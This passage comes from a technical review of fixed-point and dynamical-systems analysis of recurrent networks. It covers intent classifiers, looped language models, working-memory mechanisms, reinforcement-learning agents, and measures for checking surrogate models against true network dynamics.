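Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks sorting text into N categories use N − 1 dimensions. This makes sense because only the differences in evidence between categories matter. A line is therefore enough for two categories, but seven should require six dimensions.

Their own networks, trained to sort voice-assistant requests from the balanced SNIPS dataset into seven intents, often used fewer dimensions. The number depended on the cell type and the layer sizes, and part of the shortfall may come from counting only enough dimensions to explain 95% of the variance.

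The state started at the origin and moved outward, and requests with the same intent ended close together. The final states formed seven well-separated clusters, each in the direction that the output layer reads for its intent. Unexpectedly, the researchers found fewer stable fixed points than clusters. Searches from more than 25,000 starting states turned up only three in a 16-unit GRU and five in a 10-unit vanilla RNN, along with several saddles.

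The network can classify correctly anyway, because the output layer reads the state straight after the last word. The state only has to be in the right region at that moment. If the searches found all the attractors, running the network further without input would eventually bring the states for several intents to the same place. The number of stable points is therefore not a reliable guide to the number of categories a network can distinguish.

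The researchers then trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of airline queries, nearly three quarters of which have the intent "flight". It reached 93.7% accuracy on 16 intents, but its performance varied widely between them. The F1 score, which combines how many cases of an intent the network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that intent, was 0.97 for "flight" and 0 for "meal".

The hidden states suggest two causes of failure. Queries about meals did not form a distinct cluster, so the recurrent part of the network had not learned to separate them from other queries. Queries about flight numbers did form a reasonably distinct cluster, but the output weights for that intent did not point toward it, and the F1 score was only 0.40. Retraining just the output layer might fix the second problem but probably not the first. The evidence for individual intents is weak, though, because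 the test set had only six queries about meals and eight about flight numbers. This part of the study also relied on clusters of states, not on fixed points.

### Language models that loop one block

A looped language model applies the same block of layers many times, whereas most language models pass a text once through a stack of different layers. The best-known example in this literature is Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes how it works. Initial layers read the text once and encode it. The looped block then starts from random numbers and updates them repeatedly. It receives the encoded text again on every loop, because its state could otherwise drift away from the input. Final layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

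Each step of this dynamical system is a loop rather than a word. The text stays the same across loops, so the assumption of constant input holds exactly, whereas it is awkward for a network that reads one word at a time. But the state is much larger. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines it as the hidden vectors of all the tokens and the stored values that the attention layers use.

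The vast majority of tokens seem to reach a fixed point eventually, a finding that *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites to motivate models that search for the fixed point directly. Tokens settle at different times, however. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* measured how much each token's state in Huginn changed per loop, with 2% as the threshold for convergence. Later tokens could settle before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of loops it needed.

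Some states instead orbit or drift steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues observed both in Huginn. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined the looped block on school mathematics problems and found that the states between its layers can also orbit. For the same token, some layers often showed an orbit or a drift while others settled at a fixed point. The exact frequencies are uncertain because the automatic classification probably missed some orbits.

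A looped model's state can drift as a side effect of the model's design. *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution* (2026) trained looped models with at most eight loops, then ran them for 48. In models that add the encoded text to the state on every loop, the states moved in almost straight lines, in directions that depended on the text. Changing the strength of this added input steered the movement. A constant input that nothing cancels will keep moving the state, so steady drift alone is not evidence that the model is still computing an answer.

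Orbits are also hard to interpret. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that an orbit might support the computation or might be a slowly decaying disturbance that remains after everything else has settled. A pair of complex eigenvalues of magnitude 0.98 would still leave about half of a disturbance after 32 loops, which could easily look like a permanent cycle on a plot. Removing the rotating part of the state and checking whether the answers change would help separate the two cases. The same paper reports that looped models with the same architecture, training objective and performance can settle into different kinds of motion.

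*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as a sign that the reasoning is complete. It is complete only in the sense that further loops would not change the prediction, which may still be wrong. Convergence also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence for a literal chain of reasoning steps in the hidden states.

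### One memory task, several mechanisms

Separately trained networks can also solve the same memory task in quite different ways. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks on one task. Each network received two noisy stimuli in turn, had to remember them across delays, and then responded. To see how a network stored a stimulus, the researchers stopped the trial at the end of a delay and let the network keep running without input.

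| Mechanism | Networks | What the state does when the network runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | stays where it is |
| Slow manifold | 534 | moves to a fixed point that does not represent the memory |
| Limit cycle | 182 | approaches a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | approaches a fixed point or a loop, depending on the stimulus |

In the slow-manifold networks, the memory lies in the path the state takes toward a fixed point. The state moves so slowly in some directions that different stimuli remain distinguishable during the delay. The example Ghazizadeh and Ching analysed had only one such fixed point, so a list of its stable points would not show which stimulus was stored.

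The mechanisms also fail in different ways, so two networks with the same score on the original task can behave very differently when conditions change. Networks with direct fixed points still worked when the delay was five times as long as in training. Slow-manifold networks tolerated delays up to twice as long as in training, but gradually forgot beyond that. Slow-manifold networks coped much better with noise added to the first stimulus. In the direct networks, even moderate noise could push the state into the basin of the wrong memory, where it stayed.

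Networks initialised with strong random feedback from the output to the network tended to develop direct fixed points, while those with weak feedback developed slow manifolds and limit cycles. The sparsity of the initial connections made no significant difference to which mechanism emerged.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues examined the role of training more closely in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025). They began with networks of 100 units whose weight matrix had rank two:

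W = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ

Here m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂ are vectors with one entry per unit. If r is the network's state, then W r depends only on the two numbers κ₁ = n₁·r and κ₂ = n₂·r, which follow a closed system of equations. The whole vector field can therefore be plotted in two dimensions, so there is no need to search for fixed points in 100 dimensions or worry that a projection has distorted the picture.

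The networks had to output 0 during a delay and 1 afterwards. Some learned slow points and others learned limit cycles, but in both cases the units became active one after another. These sequences resulted from movement through a slow region or around a loop, although they can look like a separate memory mechanism in recordings of single units. The two solutions differed only after the trial, when the networks with limit cycles repeated the response and the others settled down.

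For a given delay, high learning rates tended to produce limit cycles and low ones slow points. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two simplified models. In the slow-point model, the highest usable learning rate falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay divides it by 16 to 32. In the limit-cycle model, doubling the delay divides it by only 4 to 8. So with some combinations of long delay and high learning rate, a network can learn a limit cycle but not a slow point.

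After a small change to the task, which required the output to return briefly to 0 after the response, most networks learned limit cycles, which bring the state back anyway. The mechanism could also change during training. One network first developed a line of slow points, which then curved and finally became a limit cycle.

Restricting networks to rank two might exaggerate such effects, so the researchers trained more than 35,000 networks, without that restriction, to remember which of two cues they had received. Longer delays again favoured limit cycles, and slow points disappeared when the output had to return to zero after the response.

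*Ghost mechanism*, by Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), involves several of the same researchers and is therefore not fully independent evidence. It explains how a slow point can measure a delay. Near the slow point, the state follows approximately

dκ/dt = κ² + r

where κ is the position along the slow direction and r is a small positive number. Starting from κ = 0, the state escapes after a time of π/(2√r). A network that has to wait for a time T therefore needs r = π²/(4T²), so a delay twice as long requires an r four times smaller. Training can adjust r gradually without creating or destroying any fixed points.

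Dinc and colleagues also found that a single network can combine mechanisms. A rank-two network that had to remember one of two cues first acquired two stable points, which distinguished the cues, and later two slow points, which delayed the response. In a network without the rank restriction, a slow point delayed the response to one cue, and the state took a longer, curved path for the other. The researchers presented these as representative examples, so it isn't clear how common such combinations are.

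The behaviour a network is trained to imitate can also matter. *Setting Up for Failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) studied a task in which a person or monkey sees two coloured items and must later recall the colour of the cued one. People sometimes report the colour of the wrong item. The researchers trained some networks to answer correctly and others to reproduce such errors. In recordings from macaques, the activity patterns for the two items lay in perpendicular planes before the cue and became parallel after it. Only the networks trained to make errors reproduced this sharp alignment. Some of the networks trained without errors used the same training method, so the method alone can't explain the difference. The researchers compared snapshots of activity, not fixed points, so their result is more about the geometry of the memories than the mechanism that maintains them.

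These findings show that not every task has a single mechanism, but they are compatible with the similar fixed points in the flip-flop networks. In the flip-flop task, pulses come at unpredictable times and the outputs must be correct at every step. A network whose memories faded would fail whenever the next pulse came late, and one that stored them in a cycle would have to keep the movement from affecting the output. Eight stable points are the simplest solution. In a task with a fixed delay, the state only has to be right when the response is due, and training doesn't constrain what happens later. Details such as the learning rate then determine whether the network uses stable points, slow movement or cycles.

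A fixed-point analysis of one trained network therefore shows how that network solves the task. To claim more, researchers would need to repeat the analysis across training settings as well as random seeds. They would also need to run the networks for longer than the original trials, because mechanisms that look identical during the task behave differently after that point.

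## What has it shown in agents that act in an environment?

An agent's next observation depends on what it has just done, whereas a sentiment classifier receives the same next word of a review regardless of how it interpreted the previous one. If a robot leans to the left, its sensors register the lean at the next step, and its network has to respond. Fixed-point searches hold the input constant, which breaks this loop between action and observation.

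### The joint state of agent and environment

Write s(t) for the state of the environment, o(t) for the observation that the agent receives of it, and a(t) for the agent's action. The three rules are then

h(t+1) = F(h(t), o(t))
a(t) = π(h(t), o(t))
s(t+1) = G(s(t), a(t))

Here F is the recurrent cell, π is the policy, and G stands for the rules of the environment. Apart from any randomness, the environment state s and the hidden state h together determine what happens next, but neither is enough alone, so the dynamical system to study is the joint state (s, h).

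In some agents, the last action also enters F directly. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest adds the action to the list of inputs. Another gives each action its own weight matrix, so the network follows a different map after each action. A fixed-point search on such an agent must hold both the observation and the action constant, and each action can have its own set of fixed points.

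A small example shows how much the loop matters. Suppose a deviation s from the target grows by 20% per step if the agent does nothing, and the agent has one linear unit:

s(t+1) = 1.2 s(t) + a(t)
h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + s(t)
a(t) = −k h(t)

With s held constant, the network has one stable fixed point with an eigenvalue of 0.5 for any k. The joint system has a Jacobian with rows (1.2, −k) and (1, 0.5), so its stability depends on k.

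| k | Eigenvalue of the network alone | Size of the largest joint eigenvalue | What happens to a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.12 | grows, because the correction is too weak |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.92 | oscillates and dies out |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | oscillates and grows, because the agent overcorrects |

These three agents would look identical in an analysis with frozen input, although only one can perform its task. Analyzing the network alone is also insufficient during training. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) reports that training inside the loop follows a different course from training on fixed inputs, even if the architecture and the final solution are the same. The network's own eigenvalues were not enough to reveal the stages of learning, but the eigenvalues of the coupled system of network and environment did reveal them.

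### A pendulum and a walking robot

In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) trained vanilla RNNs with 64 units to apply torque to a pendulum and balance it upright, where it is unstable. Some agents observed only the pendulum's angle, and others also observed its angular velocity.

In the agents that observed only the angle, training arranged the hidden states in a ring. A stable fixed point appeared early and gradually moved to the point on the ring representing the upright position. An unstable fixed point appeared later and moved to the point representing the pendulum hanging straight down. This is the reverse of a free pendulum, which is stable when hanging down and unstable when upright. The reversal suits a controller that has to leave the hanging position and stay at the upright one, but it does not by itself show that the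 joint system is stable at the upright position, for the reason given in the example above.

Huang and colleagues also found that reward was higher when the stable fixed point was closer to its goal, and confirmed this over five random seeds. But they measured the fixed point's distance from its final position and the gap between the current and final reward. Both are zero at the end of training by definition, so they would probably correlate even if neither influenced the other. Moving the fixed point in a trained agent and measuring the reward would be a better test.

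The agents' memory also changed during training. The five longest time constants first rose and then fell. The researchers interpret this as the agents gathering information and then keeping only what the task needs.

The difference between the two kinds of analysis is clearer in walking. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained LSTM controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. Each controller had 128 LSTM cells, so its state consisted of 256 numbers. Training passed error signals back through 16 time steps for one controller and four for the other. The 16-step controller reliably recovered from sideways pushes of about three times the robot's weight, while the four-step controller was more fragile.

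With the sensory input set to zero, the robust controller had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle between them. The fragile one had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one point on the borderline of stability. When Rush and colleagues set the sensors to zero and commanded the robots to stand, the robust one stood still and the fragile one stepped in place. The link between this behaviour and the fixed points is uncertain, because bias terms in an earlier layer still sent some input to the LSTM, and the researchers expect that both robots would stand still without it. They also analysed only one network of each kind, so the difference in the number of fixed points could be due to chance.

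During walking, the state of the robust controller circled its three fixed points without settling at any of them, so none of them represents walking. The cycle was a property of the controller and robot together, since each step the robot took changed the sensor readings that drove the next step.

The researchers therefore also pushed the hidden state while the robot walked, which revealed behavior that a list of fixed points would not have shown. A push along the direction in which the state was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while a push at right angles to it had almost no effect. This is how a stable limit cycle should respond, because it corrects displacements away from the loop but not along it. The activity returned to normal in less than half a gait cycle. When the researchers reset the whole recurrent state to zero, the fragile robot kept walking, which suggests that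 it relied more on its sensors and less on its memory.

### Unstable points in agents that make decisions

*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) also relates the hidden state to behaviour, but in a less mechanical task, where simulated insects find the source of an odour. According to Rush and colleagues, that analysis focuses on how the activity relates to localisation and navigation, so it doesn't address how the network resists disturbances.

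Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, linked fixed points to decisions more directly. Their agents moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden helicopter. In one condition, the helicopter sometimes jumped to a new place, so a surprising bag was a reason to move the bucket. In the other, surprising bags were outliers that the agent should ignore. The researchers impaired some agents to imitate decision-making problems reported in schizophrenia, for example by making them discount future rewards more steeply or randomly disrupting their hidden state.

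Kumar and colleagues searched for fixed points from 2,000 states that the agents had visited. The impaired agents generally had fewer unstable fixed points near their activity, particularly in the condition where the helicopter jumped. They suggest that good agents use the unstable directions to amplify surprising input when it matters. Consistent with this, the state near some of the unstable points tended to move along the unstable direction.

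The difference in unstable points between the two conditions was only weakly related to the difference in behaviour. Across agents, the correlation was 0.1 to 0.2, so one accounts for about 1% to 4% of the variation in the other. For the agents with randomly disrupted states, it was close to zero. The search for unstable points also left only the condition cue on and set all other inputs to zero, including the bucket's position and the last prediction error. The points may still be useful landmarks, but they describe the network with its input held fixed, whereas in the actual task every move of the bucket changes the input.

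### Cycles in mazes and video games

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched most broadly for attractors of the joint system, in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained agents to adapt to a new maze or game level using only their memory. Each trial consisted of several episodes in the same maze or level. When an episode ended, the agent went back to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the layout.

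The mazes were 10-by-10 grids with obstacles on about 30% of the squares, and the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Each agent used a vanilla RNN, a GRU or Mamba, a newer cell whose update is linear in the old state for any given input. The researchers trained some agents with PPO, a standard gradient-based method, and others with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that improve the score.

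After a few episodes, an agent typically settled on one route and repeated it. Its hidden state then traced a closed loop once per episode. The start and end of the loop were only about 0.00001 apart in the full state space, so the loop was not an artefact of plotting the state in a few dimensions. After a random push, the hidden state usually returned to the loop.

To measure this stability, Li and colleagues used the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, a version of the Lyapunov exponent for a limited number of steps. They ran an agent twice, the second time from a slightly changed state, and tracked the gap δ between the two joint states. Averaging the logarithm of the gap's growth over K steps gives

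λ = ln(δ(t+K) / δ(t)) / (K − 1)

If the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its size in 100 steps, for example, λ is about −0.05. With K set to 1,000, the values for trained agents were mostly below zero, while those for untrained networks were above zero. A stable fixed point would also give a negative value, as it would for the exponent, so the evidence for cycles comes from the indicator and the closed loops together.

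A further check examined the Jacobian at 50 states along one maze agent's loop, but it is less convincing. All the eigenvalues had negative real parts, which is enough for stability in a continuous-time system, but a GRU updates in discrete steps and has to meet a stricter condition. The calculation also ignored the changing inputs.

### Would any contracting network settle into a cycle?

Li and colleagues explain the loops with a theorem. Suppose that each step of the network, under any input, shrinks the distance between any two states to at most c times what it was, where c is below 1, and that the inputs repeat every T steps. A full period then shrinks the distance to at most cᵀ times what it was, so exactly one state returns to itself after a full period, and all other states converge to the loop that passes through it.

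This explanation also raises an objection, because the theorem applies to networks that have learned nothing. For example, under the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), an input that alternates between 1 and 0 soon makes the state alternate between about 1.33 and 0.67. The state would settle at 2 if the input stayed at 1, and at 0 if the input stayed at 0, so the loop visits neither fixed point. An agent that repeats a route between resets also receives repeating inputs. Any contracting network would then cycle, and the agent's behaviour would cause the cycle rather than result from it.

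The researchers' main reply is a test they call the action-consistency filter. They recorded the observations and actions from one episode of a trained agent, started the network from 100,000 random hidden states, and replayed the observations to it over and over for 1,000 steps. Many of the states settled into stable loops. The researchers then checked whether the network would choose the agent's original action at each point of a loop. Most loops failed because the network chose different actions, which in a real maze would have led to different observations and broken the loop. The loops that passed formed a few tight clusters, and no loops passed in untrained networks.

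This shows that repeating inputs are not enough to produce a self-sustaining cycle. But the simple objection does not account for the many loops the trained GRU had for a given sequence of observations. A network that contracted everywhere would have only one, which it would reach from any starting state. The GRU's history determined which loop it ended up in, and an agent needs this kind of dependence on the past to remember a maze.

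However, the filter doesn't show that the cycles are more than a by-product of competent, repetitive behaviour. The recorded actions came from the trained agent, so at least one of its loops should reproduce them. An untrained network would have to match them by luck, and with four possible moves, the chance of matching a ten-move route at random is about one in a million. The untrained networks would therefore fail even if the cycles were only a by-product.

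It is also unclear how much of the contraction is learned. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found that the state of an image classifier called a Continuous Thought Machine was attracted to fixed points even before training. The largest eigenvalue typically had a size of 0.05 before training and 0.15 after, so training weakened the attraction.

The untrained agents in the maze and game study diverged, but their recurrent cells may not have been the cause. In a standard Mamba cell, each step multiplies the old state by factors below 1, so two states that receive the same inputs always converge, trained or not. The untrained Mamba agents therefore probably diverged because of the loop through the environment, where a slightly different state led to a different action and then to different observations. Replaying the same observations to trained and untrained networks, and comparing how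 the gap between two states changes in each, would separate the effect of the cell from that of the environment.

### Do the cycles reflect the agent's routes?

Li and colleagues also asked whether similar routes correspond to similar cycles. They turned each route into a heat map that was brightest along the path and faded with distance, and represented each cycle by the average of its hidden states. They compared the two using canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the neural variables and a weighted sum of the behavioural variables that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, or modes, that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

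The correlations stayed above 0.7 for each of the first ten modes, in mazes and games, with both training methods, and with both GRU and Mamba cells. Distances between routes also correlated with distances between cycles, at 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes and 0.75 for GRU agents in the game Jumper.

As a control, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial cycles from random vectors, adjusted so that the output layer would choose the correct action at every step. The correlations for these cycles collapsed after three modes, so producing the right actions is not enough to explain the result. But the random vectors contained no information about the observations along the route, and any recurrent network that receives those observations will retain some. An untrained network that receives the same observations would be a fairer control. The analysis also averages each cycle into a single point,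 so it compares the cycles' positions but not their shape or timing.

The injection test gives the strongest evidence that this part of the hidden state matters. The researchers ran it only on the maze agent with a GRU. Normally, the agent needed around 250 steps to explore a maze and settle on a good route. The table shows when it typically settled after the researchers started it with a hidden state from a cycle it had already reached.

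| Starting hidden state | Typical number of steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 |
| Complete state from the cycle | about 50 |
| Top canonical modes kept, the rest randomised | about 50 |
| Top canonical modes randomised, the rest kept | about 250 |

The top modes contained nearly all the route information the agent needed, and the remaining modes contributed little. This result is causal, unlike the correlations. However, the researchers injected a single state, not a cycle. The test shows where the agent stores information about the maze, and it would still be meaningful if the state had never formed a closed loop.

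The study has other limits. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish keep moving, disturbed states took much longer to return to a stable pattern. The researchers suggest that agents in such games must react constantly, so they don't get a short, repeatable sequence of observations. All the tasks were episodic, and the researchers acknowledge that agents in continuous tasks might use fixed points or chaos instead. They didn't study how rewards guide the state toward a cycle, although that is when the agent adapts. Their heat maps are designed for movement in two dimensions and would be hard to extend to a robot arm with many joints.

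### A cycle that accompanies poor control

A cycle in an agent's hidden state does not necessarily mean the policy is good. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to land a spacecraft in the Lunar Lander game. In a vanilla RNN agent, the hidden state repeated roughly every four steps, while an episode lasted about 500 steps. The cycle was far too short to track a landing, and the researchers describe it as a collapse of the dynamics.

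They compared this agent with one in which all of a unit's outgoing weights had the same sign, as is usual for biological neurons. The second agent's hidden state changed more smoothly and corresponded better to phases of the flight, such as braking and touchdown. It also landed better, with an average score of about 45, compared with −6 for the first agent at the same learning rates. Its best score across all learning rates was about 134, compared with about 20 for the first agent.

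This shows that a rapid cycle can accompany poor control, but not that the cycle causes it. The two agents had different architectures, and the standard one may simply have trained badly. The researchers also inferred the cycle from recordings of the hidden state, without testing whether the state returned to it after being perturbed. Freezing the observations would help identify the source of the oscillation. If it continues, the recurrent network generates it alone; otherwise, it depends on feedback through the spacecraft, perhaps because the agent keeps correcting its last correction.

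### Hidden states as value gradients

We can know that a state settles or cycles without knowing what it represents. The usual view is that an agent's memory holds an estimate of whatever the agent cannot currently observe. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the memory could hold something more specific, namely how the agent's future costs would change if the state of the environment changed slightly.

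Let V(x) be the lowest total cost that an agent can expect from state x onward. The gradient of V lists how much this cost would change per small change in each variable of x. Control theory calls this gradient the co-state, λ (not to be confused with an eigenvalue). For a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where the cost of an action u is ½uᵀRu, the best action is

u = −R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ λ

The agent therefore needs to remember only the co-state, apart from what it can observe about g(x). For example, even if a robot's speed is too high, it does not affect the best action if a slightly different speed would not change the robot's future costs.

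Along the best trajectory, the equation for the co-state λ is linear apart from an added term. Linear recurrent cells and state-space models such as Mamba have updates of the same form, so their hidden states could in principle follow the co-state exactly. GRUs and LSTMs have updates of a different form but could still approximate the co-state.

This form also limits what a fixed-point search can find. If the update is h(t+1) = A h(t) + b for a constant input, and no eigenvalue of A equals 1, there is exactly one fixed point. A single cell of this kind can't have the eight stable points of the flip-flop networks or a saddle between two choices while its input is constant. If an agent with such a cell has several attractors, they must come from the loop through its actions and the environment.

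In a linear system with quadratic costs, the co-state is a fixed matrix times the state, so a linear readout can't show whether an agent represents the co-state or only the state. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simple nonlinear model of a neuron's voltage, which the agent had to bring to rest. They calculated the optimal co-states and tried to predict them from the agent's hidden states with linear regression. As a baseline, they predicted the co-states from the true state of the system, which explained 87% of the variance on the optimal trajectories. An agent that tracked only the true state could do no better than this kind of baseline, so only a result above it would be evidence that the agent represents the co-state.

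The table shows the share of variance explained minus the baseline, which the researchers recalculated for the states that each policy visited.

| Cell | Trained on reward alone | Trained with co-state objective |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| Linear recurrent unit | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6, the cell used in Mamba | +0.049 | +0.060 |

With reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the baseline. The co-state objective, which trained the hidden state to predict the gradient estimated by a second network, the critic, helped most cells exceed the baseline. It also improved the performance of simulated humanoid robots. The theory is useful for designing training, but it has little support so far as a description of ordinary agents, because most of those tested seem to have encoded the state of the system and nothing about the co-state beyond what that state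 implies.

### Explaining plans without fixed points

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Without searching for fixed points, researchers have explained how recurrent agents plan in this game. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the hidden state, to predict where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. They then edited the hidden state to contain a different plan, and the agent often followed it. Studies of the network's circuits also traced the weights that extend a planned path from one square to the next.

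This approach fits the task better because an agent solves each Sokoban puzzle once and has no repeated route on which its state could settle. A fixed-point analysis can describe where the state would eventually end up, but the agent forms its plan and has to act while the state is still changing. The injection test in the maze study resembles the Sokoban experiments more than a search for attractors, since it also identifies the relevant part of the state by changing it and observing what the agent does.

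## How can one tell whether a low-dimensional description is true to the network?

Researchers usually fit a surrogate to recorded activity and check that it reproduces activity from held-out runs, which is an easier test than the interventions in the maze and Sokoban experiments. A surrogate can pass this test almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics, because the fit constrains only its output. The latent state can contain variables that the readout ignores, and the inputs can produce activity that the dynamics should generate.

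Versteeg and colleagues built the Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit, a public collection of simulated datasets, measures and code, to expose such errors. They train networks on tasks, simulate neural recordings from those networks, and fit surrogate models to the recordings. Since they know the true network, they can compare its dynamics with the surrogate's.

### Three ways to get a one-bit memory wrong

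Versteeg and colleagues describe three failures, using a flip-flop task with a single bit.

An underfitted surrogate misses part of the network's dynamics, and the error is visible in the output. For example, the surrogate might follow the state correctly when the bit flips from negative to positive, but not when it flips back. Underfitting can result from too little capacity, too much regularisation or too little training.

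A surrogate with invented features reproduces the stored bit but also has a latent variable with no counterpart in the network. In the toolkit's illustration, the bit is switched on and then off, and the surrogate settles at a different point from where it began. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network remembers having been switched. Such surrogates often reconstruct activity better than surrogates without invented features, even on held-out data.

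The third failure, dynamical misattribution, can occur when the surrogate has to infer the inputs. The true memory receives a brief pulse and then holds the bit by itself. A surrogate could instead infer an input that stays on for as long as the bit is stored. Its latent state and output would be exactly right, but it would have no memory of its own. *BRAID* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which a surrogate that omits external inputs attributes their dynamics to the network.

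### Scoring the output and the latent state

Several of the toolkit's measures use R², which is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the quantity predicted. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Rate R² applies this to the activity of each unit and gives more weight to units that vary more:

R²(rate) = Σ Var(nᵢ) R²(nᵢ, n̂ᵢ) / Σ Var(nᵢ)

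Here nᵢ is the true activity of unit i and n̂ᵢ is the surrogate's version. In brain recordings the true firing rates are unknown, so researchers use co-smoothing. The surrogate receives the spikes of some neurons and predicts those of others:

co-smoothing = (L(n̂) − L(n̄)) / (S ln 2)

L is the log-likelihood of the held-out spikes under a Poisson model, n̂ contains the predicted rates, n̄ contains each neuron's mean rate, and S is the number of held-out spikes. The result is the information gained by using the predicted rates instead of the mean rates, in bits per spike. Neither measure can detect an invented variable that the readout ignores.

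State R² looks for such variables by predicting each latent variable ẑᵢ from the true state z with a linear function:

R²(state) = Σ Var(ẑᵢ) R²(ẑᵢ, Az + b) / Σ Var(ẑᵢ)

State R² measures how well the true state predicts the latent variables. The reverse prediction would give a perfect score to any surrogate that contained the true state, whatever else it contained. But state R² can miss underfitting. A surrogate that captured only one of three bits would have a state R² of 1, although its rate R² would be only a third if the activity depended equally on all three. State R² also penalises harmless nonlinear relabelling. If z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a latent variable equal to z³ contains the same information, but its state R² is 0.84.

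Cycle consistency tests for invented features without using the true state. It fits a linear readout from the latent variables to the surrogate's predicted log-rates and drops directions that account for less than 1% of the variance. It then inverts the readout and measures how well this recovers the latent variables. A low score means the latent state varies in ways that don't reach the output. An injective readout, which never maps two latent states to the same activity, would prevent this.

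A small example shows how these measures can disagree. Take a network of two units that both follow the rule

hᵢ(t+1) = tanh(h₁(t) + h₂(t) + u(t))

After one step the units are equal, and they then follow the one-bit rule tanh(2h + u). Suppose a surrogate has a latent variable b equal to the units' shared value, and a second bit c that flips at every pulse. The bit c records whether the number of pulses so far is even or odd, which the network does not store. Let b and c be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

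The table compares the correct description with three wrong ones. In the first wrong description, the readout sets both units to b. In the next, it sets the second unit to b + 0.3c. The last has no c and uses an inferred input to hold the bit.

| Surrogate | Rate R² | Cycle consistency | State R² | Stable points without input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dynamics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invented bit, ignored by the readout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
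| Invented bit, slightly visible in one unit | 0.955 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Inferred input holds the bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

State R² is 0.5 for both surrogates with the invented bit c because the true state predicts b perfectly and c not at all. Cycle consistency detects c only when the readout ignores it. If c affects the second unit even slightly, it can be recovered from the difference between the units, so high cycle consistency does not rule out invented features.

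Only the number of stable points shows that the last surrogate is not true to the network. Input R², which measures how well a linear function of the inferred inputs predicts the true ones, would also show this, because a sustained input predicts brief pulses poorly. But computing it requires the true inputs, which are rarely available for brain recordings.

### Comparing fixed points and eigenvalues

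Researchers compare fixed points by holding the same input constant in both systems and checking the points' number, arrangement and stability. The points' positions depend on each system's coordinates, but a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the eigenvalues at a fixed point unchanged. These eigenvalues are rates in a neural ODE and multipliers per step in a network, so a rate μ corresponds to a multiplier of e^(μΔ) when the network's step length is Δ. With Δ = 1, for example, a multiplier of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about −0.01.

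A surrogate with three latent variables has only three eigenvalues at each fixed point, so it can match at most three of a large network's. The slow and unstable ones usually matter most. Even if all of these match, the systems can behave differently away from the fixed points. For example, they might need pulses of different sizes to flip the same bit. The comparison also depends on the search for fixed points, which can miss some or count slow points as fixed.

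### Where the measures disagreed in practice

For their main test, Versteeg and colleagues simulated spikes from a GRU trained on the three-bit flip-flop task. They fitted 35 neural ODEs to the spikes, five each with 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions, and supplied the true inputs. The two-dimensional neural ODEs underfitted. Larger ones reconstructed the activity better up to a point, but their state R² and cycle consistency declined as the number of dimensions grew. The true state predicted the eighth principal component of the latent activity poorly in a 32-dimensional neural ODE, but much better in an 8-dimensional one.

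Across the 35 surrogates, co-smoothing closely tracked rate R², and cycle consistency closely tracked state R², which is encouraging for researchers who have only recordings. However, both measures assume a linear relationship between the latent state and the log-rates. The simulated data had one, so the agreement may be weaker in data without it.

The researchers also computed a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of activity would have to shift to become another. It mostly tracked reconstruction and did not change with invented features. The surrogate's largest Lyapunov exponent was closest to the true network's at 8 to 16 dimensions, where reconstruction had levelled off and invented features were beginning to appear.

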